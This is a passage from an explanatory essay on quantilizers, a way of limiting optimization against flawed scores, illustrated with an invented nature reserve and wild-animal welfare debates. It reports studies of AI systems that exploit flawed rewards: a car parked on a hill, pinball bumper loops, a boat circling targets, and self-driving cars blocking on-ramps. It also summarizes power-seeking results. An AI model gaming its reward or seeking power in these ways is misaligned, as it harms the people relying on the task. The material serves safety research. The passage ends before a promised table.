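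This argument is much weaker against a human base distribution. Most managers' plans already achieve something, so the quantilizer can use its 6.6 bits to choose among workable plans instead of constructing one from nothing.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise a further concern about uniform bases. They study systems that designers can redirect from one outcome to another by changing the goal. In one example, the video game character Pac-Man can die immediately or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and surviving is best in four of them. Surviving is best under more goals because it leads to more outcomes.

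Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same pattern holds for several kinds of decision-maker, including quantilizers whose base distribution gives every available outcome equal probability. Suppose that returning a reserve to its owners leads to one outcome, while keeping control of it leaves ten open. For any set of scores, at least ten times as many ways of assigning them to outcomes make the quantilizer more likely to keep control as make it more likely to return the reserve. Turner and Tadepalli describe keeping options open in this way as seeking power.

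The proof relies on treating all outcomes alike, so it doesn't cover a quantilizer based on human practice. If managers routinely return land to its owners, D gives that outcome plenty of probability. The result also holds only for most ways of assigning scores, so we can't use it to predict what any particular score will favour. For example, a score based on suffering may favour an empty valley, which leaves very few options open for anyone. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

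### Asking people when the model is uncertain

If the danger comes from situations in which the model doesn't know what people would do, the model could ask them. Cohen and colleagues propose using an imitator that Cohen developed earlier with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

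The next table applies this to the new deer disease, with invented numbers. The three hypotheses have weights of 50%, 40% and 10%.

| Response | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Weighted average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the deer | 70% | 50% | 60% | 61% | 50% |
| Fence them in | 30% | 50% | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| Kill every deer | 0% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask for help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

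An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, so a quantilizer with q = 1% could kill the herd every time. A quantilizer using the cautious imitator never would, because two plausible hypotheses rule out killing the herd.

If the imitator keeps the correct hypothesis, the cautious probability of an action a is at most the true human probability, D(a). A quantilizer that samples from the cautious probabilities, and asks for help whenever they add up to less than q, would therefore take each action at most D(a)/q of the time. This restores the original cap without requiring the designers to know D exactly.

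The guarantee depends on keeping enough hypotheses. If the correct one started with a weight of one in a million, designers who want 99% confidence of keeping it must set the plausibility cutoff below one in 100 million. With so many hypotheses remaining, the imitator may ask for help very often at first. Cohen and colleagues cite a result showing that requests become rare over time, but they expect the continuing need for human oversight to be a significant drawback. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator. Training several models and comparing them might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

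*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) studies a much easier approach to build, in which a language-model agent can end a task if it can't proceed safely. But the agent has to recognize the danger itself, and there is no mathematical limit on what it does when it fails to. Quitting can also cause harm. If the agent stops work during an outbreak, the deer keep getting sick until someone takes over.

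Designers could also apply the cautious rule to the disagreement over weighting. In the first table, clearing land made up 0.2% of projects, 1% of spending and 5% of hectares. If designers take the lowest of the three shares for every action, clearing land gets 0.2% and fox vaccination gets 4%. A quantilizer with q = 5% would then clear land 4% of the time, vaccinate foxes 80% of the time and give deer contraceptives 16% of the time. It would stay within the cap under all three ways of counting, so people who disagree about the weighting could still accept the same system.

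The designers would first have to agree on which weightings to include. Adding a weighting can lower an action's share but never raise it, and a single weighting that gives an action a share of zero blocks it. For example, someone could insist on including the practice of reserves that have never vaccinated a fox, which would prevent the quantilizer from ever vaccinating one. The more weightings the designers include to satisfy everyone, the more often the system has to stop and ask people what to do.

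## Whether the protection survives many separate decisions

A quantilizer's guarantee covers a single draw, but a system in charge of wild land would draw many times. At q = 1%, the depopulation plan that managers would choose one time in a million could come up once in 10,000 draws. At that rate, the system would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of carrying out the plan at least once in 10,000 independent draws. A system that made one decision a week for each of 200 reserves would reach 10,000 draws in less than a year.

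Human managers making the same 10,000 decisions would have about a 1% chance of choosing the plan. The guarantee still holds, because the expected number of depopulated reserves has risen from 0.01 to 1, the hundredfold increase it allows. But to keep the system's chance below 1%, designers would need a source that chose the plan less than once in 100 million decisions.

People would probably notice an emptied reserve and switch the system off. Damage that builds up through many ordinary decisions is harder to notice, and the guarantee does much less to prevent it.

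### A hundred parcels of land

Suppose a region has 100 parcels of wild land, and clearing a parcel has the highest suffering score. Suppose also that managers clear one parcel in ten, which is far more than the share of the world's forest that people clear in a year. If a quantilizer with q = 10% decides on each parcel separately, clearing fills the entire top 10% of the base distribution every time, so the system clears all 100 parcels.

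If human managers made these choices independently, they would clear every parcel with probability 0.1^100 = 10^−100. The system is certain to clear them all, yet each decision stays within the cap, which lets a 10% probability rise to 10% / 0.1 = 100%. The tenfold increases multiply, so in general an outcome that requires k separate actions can become up to (1/q)^k times as likely.

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system faces the same kind of decision many times. An answer to the forum question *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution* makes a similar point. Taking 100 actions in a row that each rank at the 99th percentile isn't the same as choosing a 99th-percentile policy, and the results soon leave the range of human behaviour. The writer adds that this may not be all bad, since people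 want powerful AI to do things that humans can't already do, such as curing cancer.

The steps can differ from one another. A system could drain a reserve's ponds, stop winter feeding, fence off the route to the next valley, burn the undergrowth and issue more hunting permits. If managers took each of these steps independently one time in ten, they would take all five once in 100,000 cases. A quantilizer with q = 10% would take all five if the score for each step included effects far enough ahead to reward emptying the reserve. Designers could instead score each step by how managers would judge the reserve a few months later. That would make long schemes harder, but the system would then depend on managers recognizing slow damage early.

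Choosing one plan for all the parcels together avoids most of the problem. The quantilizer now ranks complete plans, each of which says what happens to all 100 parcels, and draws from the top 10%. Under independent human choices, the number of cleared parcels averages 10 but varies from plan to plan. About 7.3% of plans clear 15 or more parcels, with an average of 16.1, and another 5.1% clear exactly 14. The quantilizer keeps all the plans in the first group and fills the remaining 2.7% from the second, so the average number of parcels it clears is:

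(7.3% × 16.1 + 2.7% × 14) / 10% ≈ 15.5

The system still clears more land than people do, but its chance of clearing the whole region is at most ten times 10^−100.

### Damage that adds up and damage that doesn't

Taylor also considered a series of independent decisions in which the scores and the hidden costs both add up. In that case, the original guarantee still holds when each decision is made separately. Each decision has an expected hidden cost of at most 1/q times the human average, so the same is true of the total.

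If every cleared parcel does hidden harm of 30, human managers cause an average of 300 across the region. The quantilizer that clears everything causes 3,000, ten times as much, which is within the guarantee. Whether clearing the whole region breaks the guarantee therefore depends on how the harms from separate parcels combine.

Ecological harm often doesn't add up this way. Suppose a bird found only in this region dies out once 30 parcels are cleared, and its loss adds 1,000,000 to the harm. Independent human choices would reach 30 parcels about one time in 41 million, so the expected added harm is about 0.024. A quantilizer that chooses one joint plan raises this to 0.24, while one that decides parcel by parcel always drives the bird extinct, which raises the expected added harm to 1,000,000.

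Damage can also accelerate without a sharp threshold. Ecologists often use a rough rule that the number of species an area can support grows with about the fourth root of its size. Under this rule, clearing the first tenth of an isolated habitat eventually removes about 3% of its species, while clearing the last tenth removes the remaining 56%. This illustrates why the harm from clearing a parcel depends on how much habitat is left.

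The next table applies both tests to the invented region. It includes a compromise in which designers divide the parcels into ten groups of ten and let the system choose a plan for each group. Every quantilizer has q = 10%.

| How the decisions are made | Parcels cleared, on average | Share of species lost | Chance of clearing 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent human choices | 10 | 3% | 1 in 41 million |
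| One plan for all 100 parcels | 15.5 | 4% | 1 in 4 million |
| Ten plans for ten parcels each | 28.5 | 8% | 30% |
| A separate decision for each parcel | 100 | 100% | 100% |

Even ten separate draws remove most of the protection against crossing the threshold. The group plans clear fewer than a third of the parcels on average, but that is enough to put the bird at serious risk.

In other cases, the first clearing does nearly all the harm, for example by opening a remote forest to roads and poachers, and later clearings make little difference. Human managers would almost certainly clear at least one of the 100 parcels anyway, so the system could hardly make things worse. But a designer who relied on this would have to know which kind of damage to expect. Delon and Purves warn about abrupt shifts in ecosystems, which is a reason not to assume that losses add up.

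### Quantilizers for a sequence of decisions

In land management, each decision usually changes the situation that managers face next. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completed an extension of quantilizers to problems of this kind.

The extension uses a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. Every state has a known score and a hidden cost that is never negative. A policy's total score and total cost are averages over the states it passes through, usually with less weight on later ones. Designers know nothing about the hidden costs except that they average at most k under human practice.

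As in Taylor's proof, the system looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result when the hidden costs fall in the worst possible places. Kosoy proved that the guaranteed result is:

average score − k × R

R is the largest factor by which the policy increases the share of time spent in any state, compared with human practice. The guarantee for a single choice had the same form, with 1/q in place of R. The system rejects any policy that might reach a state human managers never reach, because R is then infinite.

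In the 100-parcel example, let the state be the number of parcels cleared by the end, each worth one point, and let k be 0.1. Imitation guarantees 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. Choosing one joint plan at q = 10% guarantees 15.5 − 1 = 14.5. Deciding parcel by parcel scores 100, but R is 10^100, so the guaranteed result is below −10^98.

Kosoy also proved that the best policy needs only the current state and the date as inputs. If each period counts for a fixed fraction of the one before it, even the date is unnecessary. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the best policy may have to be random. A computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

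Damage with a threshold fits this framework if each state describes the whole region. The hidden cost can be zero for every state with 29 cleared parcels and enormous for every state with 30. But 100 parcels that can each be wild or cleared have 2^100 possible arrangements, about 10^30, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of its input would take too long. Recording only the number of cleared parcels reduces this to 101 states, but those states don't show whether the remaining habitat is connected or fragmented.

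The state also has to include any history that matters. A regrown wood may look like an old one in satellite images but lack the beetles that live in ancient trees. Giving less weight to later years can make permanent losses look small. If each year counts for 3% less than the year before, an extinction a century from now counts only about 5% as much as the same extinction today.

The extension also relies on forecasts, unlike the original cap. Kosoy's result limits how often the system reaches each state, so calculating R requires the correct probabilities of moving between states. In ecology the system usually wouldn't know these probabilities, a case Kosoy left for later work. A plain quantilizer that ranks complete policies avoids this problem because its cap applies to the policies themselves and covers any harm they do, however the effects of separate decisions combine.

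*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a system whose observed rewards are wrong in some states. The system explores every state, makes a single random choice among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays in the state it chose. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, 1% of states have false readings, and at least 10% of states appear to be worth 0.9 or more. At least nine in ten of those high-reward states then have correct readings, so the final state is worth at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average.

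Because the system makes only one such choice, its errors don't multiply. But it first has to visit every state, and in a real valley that includes the state with no animals. The simple version of the result assumes that the system can stay in any state, so it doesn't account for extinction as an irreversible mistake. It also treats all states alike instead of favouring those people would bring about.

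### The price of ranking whole plans

A joint plan limits good actions as much as bad ones. If the highest-scoring action were vaccinating foxes, a quantilizer that decided separately for each parcel would vaccinate on all 100. With one joint plan, it would vaccinate on about 15.5. Even at q = 1%, that number would rise only to about 19.

The gain shrinks further as the region grows. With 10,000 parcels, independent managers would vaccinate on about 1,000, and a joint plan at q = 10% on about 1,053. Unusual choices on different parcels tend to cancel out, so the best tenth of plans look much like the average plan. If managers chose independently, a quantilizer that drew one plan for a whole continent would do little more than imitate them.

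Designers could keep the decisions separate and use a much larger q for each one. To limit the combined increase to a factor of ten over 100 parcels, they would need a q of about 97.7% for each decision, because 0.977^100 is about 0.1. The system would then vaccinate on only 10.2 parcels on average, so ranking complete plans makes better use of the same limit.

It would make sense to decide separately about actions whose harms add up and jointly about the rest. Vaccinating foxes in one reserve probably does little to change the harm from vaccinating them in another, while clearing land often affects the value of the land around it. But someone would have to sort the actions correctly, and a programme that seems harmless can have cumulative effects that nobody has noticed.

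A joint plan can include instructions for droughts and outbreaks, but after ten years people will know more and want a new one. Each new draw multiplies the possible increase in an outcome's probability. At q = 10%, one draw can make an outcome up to ten times as likely, so three draws could make an outcome that depends on all of them up to a thousand times as likely.

The base distribution is a bigger problem, because it now has to cover complete plans. Knowing that managers clear one parcel in ten isn't enough. Suppose crop prices are high one year in ten, and managers clear every parcel in those years and none in other years. The average is still one parcel in ten, but clearing the whole region has a probability of 10%. A quantilizer with q = 10% that ranks joint plans would select it every time.

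Real decisions fall between these extremes, since landowners respond to the same prices, roads and laws. Between 1950 and 1970, people destroyed nearly half of the coastal marshes in Connecticut and Massachusetts, one small tract at a time, although nobody had planned to lose so many. The ecologist William Odum described this in 1982 as an example of "the tyranny of small decisions", a phrase he borrowed from the economist Alfred Kahn. Human practice can therefore produce region-wide damage much more often than it would if people chose independently. But people sometimes stop once they see how much they have lost, which makes the worst outcomes rarer.

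History offers few examples for measuring this. If each of about 195 countries had made a new national land plan every decade for a century, there would be 1,950 plans. If none of them had removed most of the country's wild animals, the true rate of such plans could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At q = 1%, the quantilizer could then choose such a plan up to 15% of the time. Even this bound assumes that the plans are independent and that old plans are a fair guide to new ones.

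Designers could use a learned model to simulate more regional plans, but it would have to predict how thousands of people respond to one another in situations that have never occurred. Cohen and colleagues found that keeping an AI's behavior close to a learned model of people is unreliable in such situations. The only real example of a plan covering the whole planet is what people have done so far.

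## Whether human practice hides losses, gains or both

The guarantees so far assume that an action can be worse than its suffering score but never better. That could be wrong in the invented nature reserve, where replanting woodland scored −10 because it adds animals that can suffer. Animals in a new wood presumably also enjoy parts of their lives, its bees may pollinate nearby orchards, and rare plants gain a place to grow. The score leaves out these benefits, so replanting could easily have a positive hidden value.

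Suppose these unrecorded benefits are worth 70, in the same units as the score. Managers replant woodland 20% of the time, so their average total value rises by 14, from −0.1 to 13.9. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 never replants woodland, so its average stays at 13.6, slightly below what plain imitation of the managers would achieve.

### What Carey proved about hidden gains

Carey assumes that designers know only that the average hidden value of human practice is at least −k, not which actions account for it. The table shows the average total value (score plus hidden value) that each rule can guarantee. This guarantee depends on how good or bad hidden value can be.

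| Limit on hidden value | Imitation | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above B | average score − k | average score − k/q − B(1 − q)/q | no guarantee if managers never take its action |
| Never below −L | average score − k | average score − L | top score − L |
| No limit either way | average score − k | no guarantee | no guarantee |

When hidden gains can't exceed B but losses can be any size, the quantilizer's guarantee depends on B. If B = 0, the guarantee is the same as Taylor's original bound, which deducts 10 from the average score when k = 1 and q = 0.1. If B = 5, with the same k and q, the deduction is 10 + 5 × 0.9/0.1 = 55. Imitation's deduction is 1 in both cases, because a system that copies managers gets the same average hidden value as they do.

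The deduction rises from 10 to 55 because gains can mask losses in the average. The quantilizer discards nine-tenths of human practice. If every discarded action has a hidden gain of 5, those actions add 4.5 to the managers' average. For the overall average to be −1, the remaining tenth must contribute −5.5, so its actions average −55. The quantilizer takes only those actions, even though the average loss across all human practice is just 1.

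This is the worst case. If only one discarded action in ten had a hidden gain of 5 and the rest had none, the deduction would be 14.5. But even small hidden gains can remove the quantilizer's advantage. In the reserve, where k was 3, the quantilizer guaranteed 13.6 and imitation −0.1. Imitation has the better guarantee once B exceeds about 1.5, far below the fox vaccine's score of 40.

If gains can be any size but losses can't exceed L, Carey proved that no rule can guarantee more than the better of imitation and maximization. Huge gains among the actions a quantilizer discards could offset, and so hide, a loss of L in every action it keeps. The quantilizer would then lose as much as the maximizer and score lower. In the reserve, with L = 3,000, imitation guarantees −0.1, the maximizer −2,000 and the quantilizer about −2,956. With L = 500, the maximizer guarantees +500, the best of the three.

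If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee, because any other rule takes some actions more often than managers do and others less often. Suppose vaccinating foxes has a hidden value of −200 and replanting woodland has a hidden value of +39. Managers vaccinate 3.9% of the time and replant 20% of the time, so their average hidden value is zero. The quantilizer vaccinates 39% of the time and never replants, so its average is −78. If both hidden values were a thousand times larger, the managers' average would still be zero, but the quantilizer's would be −78,000.

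These results assume that designers know only the net figure for human practice, but they would learn more by measuring losses separately from gains. The quantilizer's hidden losses are at most 1/q times the managers', before subtracting any gains. In the example with B = 5, the managers' losses alone are 5.5, so the limit at q = 0.1 is 55. If an audit found losses of only 1.2, the deduction at the same q could not exceed 12, however large the gains were. But the quantilizer could still miss those gains, so imitation might do better.

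### Losses and gains in an ecosystem

Conservationists worry about losses that nobody records. People who clear an isolated patch of forest can wipe out insects and plants before anyone has named them. Even suspected losses are hard to confirm. Botanists once believed that about 90 plant species died out when farmers cleared Centinela, a forested ridge in western Ecuador. In 2024 Dawson White and colleagues reported that nearly all of them also grew elsewhere. An estimate of k could therefore be far too low or far too high.

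People's values also affect what counts as a loss. Sandler and Palmer describe Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's view that wild animals form sovereign communities, which people have no right to reorganize to improve the animals' welfare. On that view, even a successful contraception programme involves a hidden loss. Others value ecosystems for their history, their cultural meaning or what scientists can learn from them, and deny that these values reduce to a single kind.

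Ordinary management can also have benefits that nobody plans or records. A warden who has no time to mow a field leaves flowers for wild bees, which may then pollinate a neighbour's crops. A suffering score could easily rank this neglect low, because an unmown field usually holds more insects. The hidden gains may therefore be concentrated in the actions a quantilizer discards.

Keeping a species also preserves future options, so *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* made a deduction for damage that is hard to reverse. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, calls such a deduction an "irreversibility premium" and argues for it on welfare grounds alone.

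Nobody can say how valuable such an option might become, so B is hard to estimate. Hidden gains and losses are probably modest in a small fenced reserve with only common species, but they could be enormous for a decision about a whole continent. Under Carey's results, the case for plain imitation gets stronger as the decision gets larger, unless someone can measure the losses separately.

### The status quo as a baseline

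Many welfare advocates doubt that an AI system should stay close to current practice. Katz calls wild nature an "ongoing catastrophe" and argues that, even if wild animals' lives are generally worth living, they are in many ways like human lives during famine or war. Someone who agrees won't be very reassured by a promise that the system won't do much worse than today's managers.

Advocates also argue that familiar kinds of help don't address the causes of wild animals' suffering. In Katz's example, if people only feed feral cats, the population grows until food runs short again, whereas neutering them reduces the competition for food. Katz attributes most wild suffering to high birth rates, limited resources and antagonistic behaviour such as predation, and concludes that only changes to whole ecosystems would help much. Managers rarely attempt such changes for the animals' sake.

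The disagreement is partly about what people owe wild animals. Sandler and Palmer distinguish negative duties not to harm others from positive duties to help them. They imagine a hiker who finds a tortoise stuck on its back and could easily turn it over. Someone who accepts only negative duties could treat leaving the tortoise or a valley alone as neutral, while someone who accepts a positive duty would count both as failures to help.

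However, a bad status quo isn't by itself a reason to choose a riskier rule. Suppose designers subtract 500 from the value of every option because of the suffering people have failed to prevent. With k = 1, q = 0.1 and no hidden gains, imitation's total deduction rises from 1 to 501 and the quantilizer's from 10 to 510, so the difference is still 9. The condition of nature affects the choice only if it changes how much different actions could gain or lose.

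Human practice could hide only limited losses if life in the wild were already about as bad as it could be, because no plan could then make things much worse. In that case, Carey's result for limited losses would favour either maximization or imitation over a quantilizer. But suffering can still grow if the number of animals grows, and even Katz, who considers the situation urgent, recommends caution about irreversible changes.

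### Whether wild lives are bad on balance

Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* (2023) defines a net-negative life as one that an individual would rather not have lived because its bad experiences outweighed its good ones. Nobody has measured how many wild animals have such lives, so both sides rely heavily on arguments from ecology and evolution.

Pessimists emphasize early death, as *Against Nature* did with tuna. Wild Animal Initiative cites the philosopher Oscar Horta's example of Atlantic cod, of which only about one hatchling in a million reaches adulthood. If each of the others had a life worth −1, the survivor's life would have to be worth about a million to offset them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* adds that even the adults of species that produce huge numbers of young often live only weeks or months.

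In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a mathematical model that seemed to show that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. Ng and Zach Groff's 2019 paper, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, corrected an error in the model. The corrected model doesn't show which predominates. Under it, a higher rate of failure to reproduce can even improve average welfare.

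This surprising result depends on the assumption that suffering uses biological resources, such as energy. If animals can hardly avoid a certain kind of suffering, intense pain wastes those resources and does little to help them learn, so natural selection should make it milder. By this reasoning, young animals that are almost certain to die might suffer less than people assume.

*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, an online essay, accepts that this could be true of adult mayflies, which live for only a day or two and barely need to protect their limbs. It's much less plausible for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die young, but those that survive may live for more than 50 years and need to learn to avoid injury. Natural selection favours whatever helps the survivors, even if it causes the other hatchlings pain.

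Hunger can't fade because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Internal parasites and arthritis can also cause lasting pain that the animal can do nothing about. Evolution does little to prevent pain that comes after an animal has bred. An animal in constant pain can often still reproduce, whereas one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive. The essay uses these examples to reject an easy argument for optimism, but it doesn't conclude that wild lives are bad overall. It recommends either remaining uncertain or studying the lives of individual animals.

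The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit make a more direct case for optimism in *Positive wild animal welfare* (2023). Katz summarizes their reasons:

- Most deaths are short compared with the lives that precede them.
- Shock may numb the pain of the most violent deaths, such as being eaten by a predator.
- Signs of stress don't prove that an animal is having a bad experience.
- Bad experiences often come with good ones, as hunger does with the pleasure of eating.
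- Ordinary moments may feel good, because animals that value their lives try harder to keep living.

A young fish that lives for three days and takes ten minutes to die has 431 ten-minute periods before its death. If those periods are mildly pleasant, the death must be more than 431 times as intense as one of them to make the whole life bad. If the fish instead spends its last day starving, the starvation only has to be more than twice as intense as the earlier pleasure. If ordinary moments feel like nothing, any painful death is enough. Nobody knows which of these descriptions fits most young fish, if they are conscious at all.

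Katz agrees that such arguments justify uncertainty but thinks they don't justify optimism. People don't consider a violent human death acceptable because it was quick or because shock dulled the pain. Hunger and fear already drive animals to stay alive, so evolution doesn't require ordinary life to be pleasant. Katz also points out that Browning and Veit accept that nature contains a lot of suffering, whether or not it predominates.

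### How the answer affects the case for a quantilizer

In the invented valley from the first section, removing all the animals raised net welfare by 20 if their lives were mostly bad and lowered it by 30 if they were mostly good, while vaccination raised it by 17 either way. Removal scored 100 in both cases, but its hidden loss, the pleasure the animals would have had, was 80 in the first case and 130 in the second. In terms of welfare alone, the dispute about wild lives is therefore about whether removal's hidden loss is larger than its score.

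If most wild lives are good, depopulation plans have a larger hidden cost, and a check on them is very valuable. But the suffering score is then also a poor guide to ordinary conservation. Restoring habitat creates more good lives, yet the quantilizer tends to discard such projects, so imitating human practice could do better, as in the woodland example. Designers could fix much of this by including pleasure in the score, if they could measure it.

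If most wild lives are bad, removing animals can be better than vaccinating them on welfare grounds alone, so the quantilizer may block a plan that a strict welfare advocate would support. The quantilizer could still do better than imitation by that advocate's standards, because it discards many projects that increase animal populations. Wild Animal Initiative notes that such projects harm animals whose lives are net-negative on average.

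Even so, accepting that most wild lives are bad doesn't mean accepting depopulation. *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* notes that people who believe suffering predominates still have strong reasons to avoid, for example, campaigning to destroy the rainforest. The destruction would be irreversible, its side effects would be uncertain, and there are good norms against fanaticism and acting unilaterally. Under a suffering score, irreversibility would even count in the plan's favour, because the reduction in suffering would be permanent.

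For someone who is unsure, the answer depends on how likely bad lives are. Let p be the probability that the valley's animals have mostly bad lives. Removing them changes expected welfare by:

20p − 30(1 − p) = 50p − 30

Removal is better than leaving the valley alone only if p is above 60%, and better than vaccination only if p is above 94%. With these numbers, someone 90% sure that the animals' lives were bad should still choose vaccination. Vaccination also leaves time to learn more, because people could still remove the animals later but might not be able to restore a lost ecosystem.

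A quantilizer doesn't make this calculation, because the suffering score is the same for every value of p. Wild Animal Initiative suggests looking for interventions that would be good under a range of assumptions. In some populations, for example, contraception might prevent many early deaths without changing the total number of animals. Designers could have the quantilizer rank only actions that keep animal numbers roughly stable, which would reduce how much pleasure the score could leave out. But this rule, like the filter against actions that leave far fewer animals, would depend on uncertain forecasts of animal numbers.

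## How strictly to select, and what experiments show

After choosing a base distribution, designers must choose q. If q is too large, the quantilizer keeps so many mediocre actions that it barely improves on imitation, and if q is too small, it keeps little except extreme, harmful actions. With some scores, no value of q works because all the high-scoring actions are harmful.

### Choosing q in the invented reserve

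In the invented reserve, sterilizing nearly every animal scores 1,000 but causes hidden harm of 3,000. The other nine actions cause no hidden harm. The table shows what happens as q shrinks.

| q | Chance of sterilization | Average score | Average total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.1% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| 15% | 0.7% | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| 10% | 1% | 43.6 | 13.6 |
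| 4% | 2.5% | 64 | −11 |
| 1% | 10% | 136 | −164 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | −2,000 |

The average score keeps rising as q falls, but the total value peaks at q = 15% and drops below that of imitation at about 5.5%. Designers can see only the score, so they can't tell when lowering q starts to reduce the total value.

The best q also depends on how bad the worst action is. If sterilization caused 5,000 in hidden harm, the best q would be 25%. If it caused more than about 28,000, imitation would do better than every quantilizer.

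Designers who know k, the average hidden harm of human practice, can choose the q that maximizes Carey's guarantee, which is the average score minus k/q. In the reserve, k is 3, and this method correctly gives a q of 15%.

Mistakes about k can greatly reduce the total value. Designers who thought k was 1 would choose q = 4% and expect a total value of at least 39, but they would get −11. Choosing too large a q lowers the total value much less. At q = 25% it is 15.4, only slightly below the best possible. So designers who are unsure about k should choose a larger q than their best estimate suggests.

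No choice of q helps if the total value falls as the score rises. Suppose the designers score each action by how many fewer insects will suffer. The top-scoring actions might then be spraying fields, draining marshes and paving meadows. If each of these did hidden harm equal to twice its score, the highest-scoring action would be the worst, and every quantilizer would do worse than imitation. The designers would need a different score, but they could at least catch a case this obvious by reading the top-scoring actions before running the system.

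### Two changes to the rule

A different rule would draw from all the actions that score within some percentage of the maximum, instead of from the top share of human practice. This avoids keeping mediocre actions, but it can easily be too strict. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* discusses a boat-racing game in which an AI system circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a system that drew from actions within 20% of the maximum could choose among many ways to win. In the reserve, however, the fox vaccine scores 40 and sterilization 1,000, so the designers would have to accept scores 96% below the maximum to include the vaccine.

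Capping the score works better here because it protects designers who set q too low. If no action can score more than 30, then sterilization, the fox vaccine and the deer contraceptives all tie for the top score. A system that breaks ties in proportion to D would then sterilize the reserve 1% of the time at any q up to 10%.

To set a cap, designers need a target that managers could clearly reach by ordinary means, such as "eliminate rabies among the foxes in this reserve." If one safe plan reaches that target, many similar plans probably do too. The goal "minimize suffering" has no natural stopping point, so someone has to decide how much reduction is enough.

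### Quantilizers that learned from human players

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in 2019. In each, the system received a flawed score, and Carey measured its performance by a true reward hidden from the system.

| Task | Score given to the system | True reward | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
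| Hopper, a simulated robot that hops | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey ranked the human demonstrations by the flawed score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey tested values of q from 50% down to 1%, with five training runs for each, and compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a system that used reinforcement learning to maximize the score.

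The maximizers exploited the flaw every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball system kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks, including two where the theoretical guarantee did not apply.

The quantilizers did much worse against imitation than against the maximizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat imitation, but those with larger q improved on it little or not at all. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but across the tasks this is true only of the maximizer baselines.

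Video Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, because the hidden penalty could only lower the reward. But selecting by points produced no clear trend even in the points that the trained networks earned. Small samples may be part of the reason. The top 1% contained about four of the 380 Video Pinball games and nine of the Mountain Car demonstrations. The best result came from the task with the most demonstrations, where the top 1% contained 38.

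The score in Hopper was also more helpful because human players who leaned further forward tended to perform better, so choosing those who leaned furthest also chose better players. A suffering score would be helpful in the same way only if the land managers who reduce suffering most also do well by everything the score omits.

### One false tile on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports an even simpler experiment from 2017. A system moves around a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four good tiles are worth 0.9 each, and ordinary tiles are worth 0.1 each. One false tile appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing.

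A standard reinforcement-learning system spent almost all its time on the false tile and averaged about 0.009 when there was one good tile. The quantilizer chose at random among tiles that appeared to exceed a threshold. The results below are averages over 100 runs.

| Threshold | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
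| 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

With one good tile, all three thresholds exclude the ordinary tiles and admit the same two others, so the rule as the paper defines it should choose the good tile half the time and average 0.45 at every threshold. The drop to 0.049 at a stricter threshold probably comes from how the program learned or explored, so it is weak evidence about the effect of strictness.

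The results for two and four good tiles are close to the 0.60 and 0.72 that the rule predicts. They show that a quantilizer does better when good options outnumber false ones near the top of the ranking. In the reserve, the fox vaccine likewise makes the quantilizer less likely to choose the sterilization plan, and a second common, helpful action with a high score would lower that chance further.

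### Limiting how far a system moves from a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested a related idea on more realistic tasks. Their systems maximized a flawed score, minus a penalty for departing from a reasonable base policy, instead of quantilizing.

In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars were scored on the average speed of all vehicles, since a higher average usually means shorter journeys. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic moving freely, and the drivers behind them were stuck. The score for a simulated pandemic left out the political damage from some decisions, and the score for a simulated diabetes patient gave more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. The fourth task was to train a chatbot using a weak model of human preferences.

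The next table shows true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

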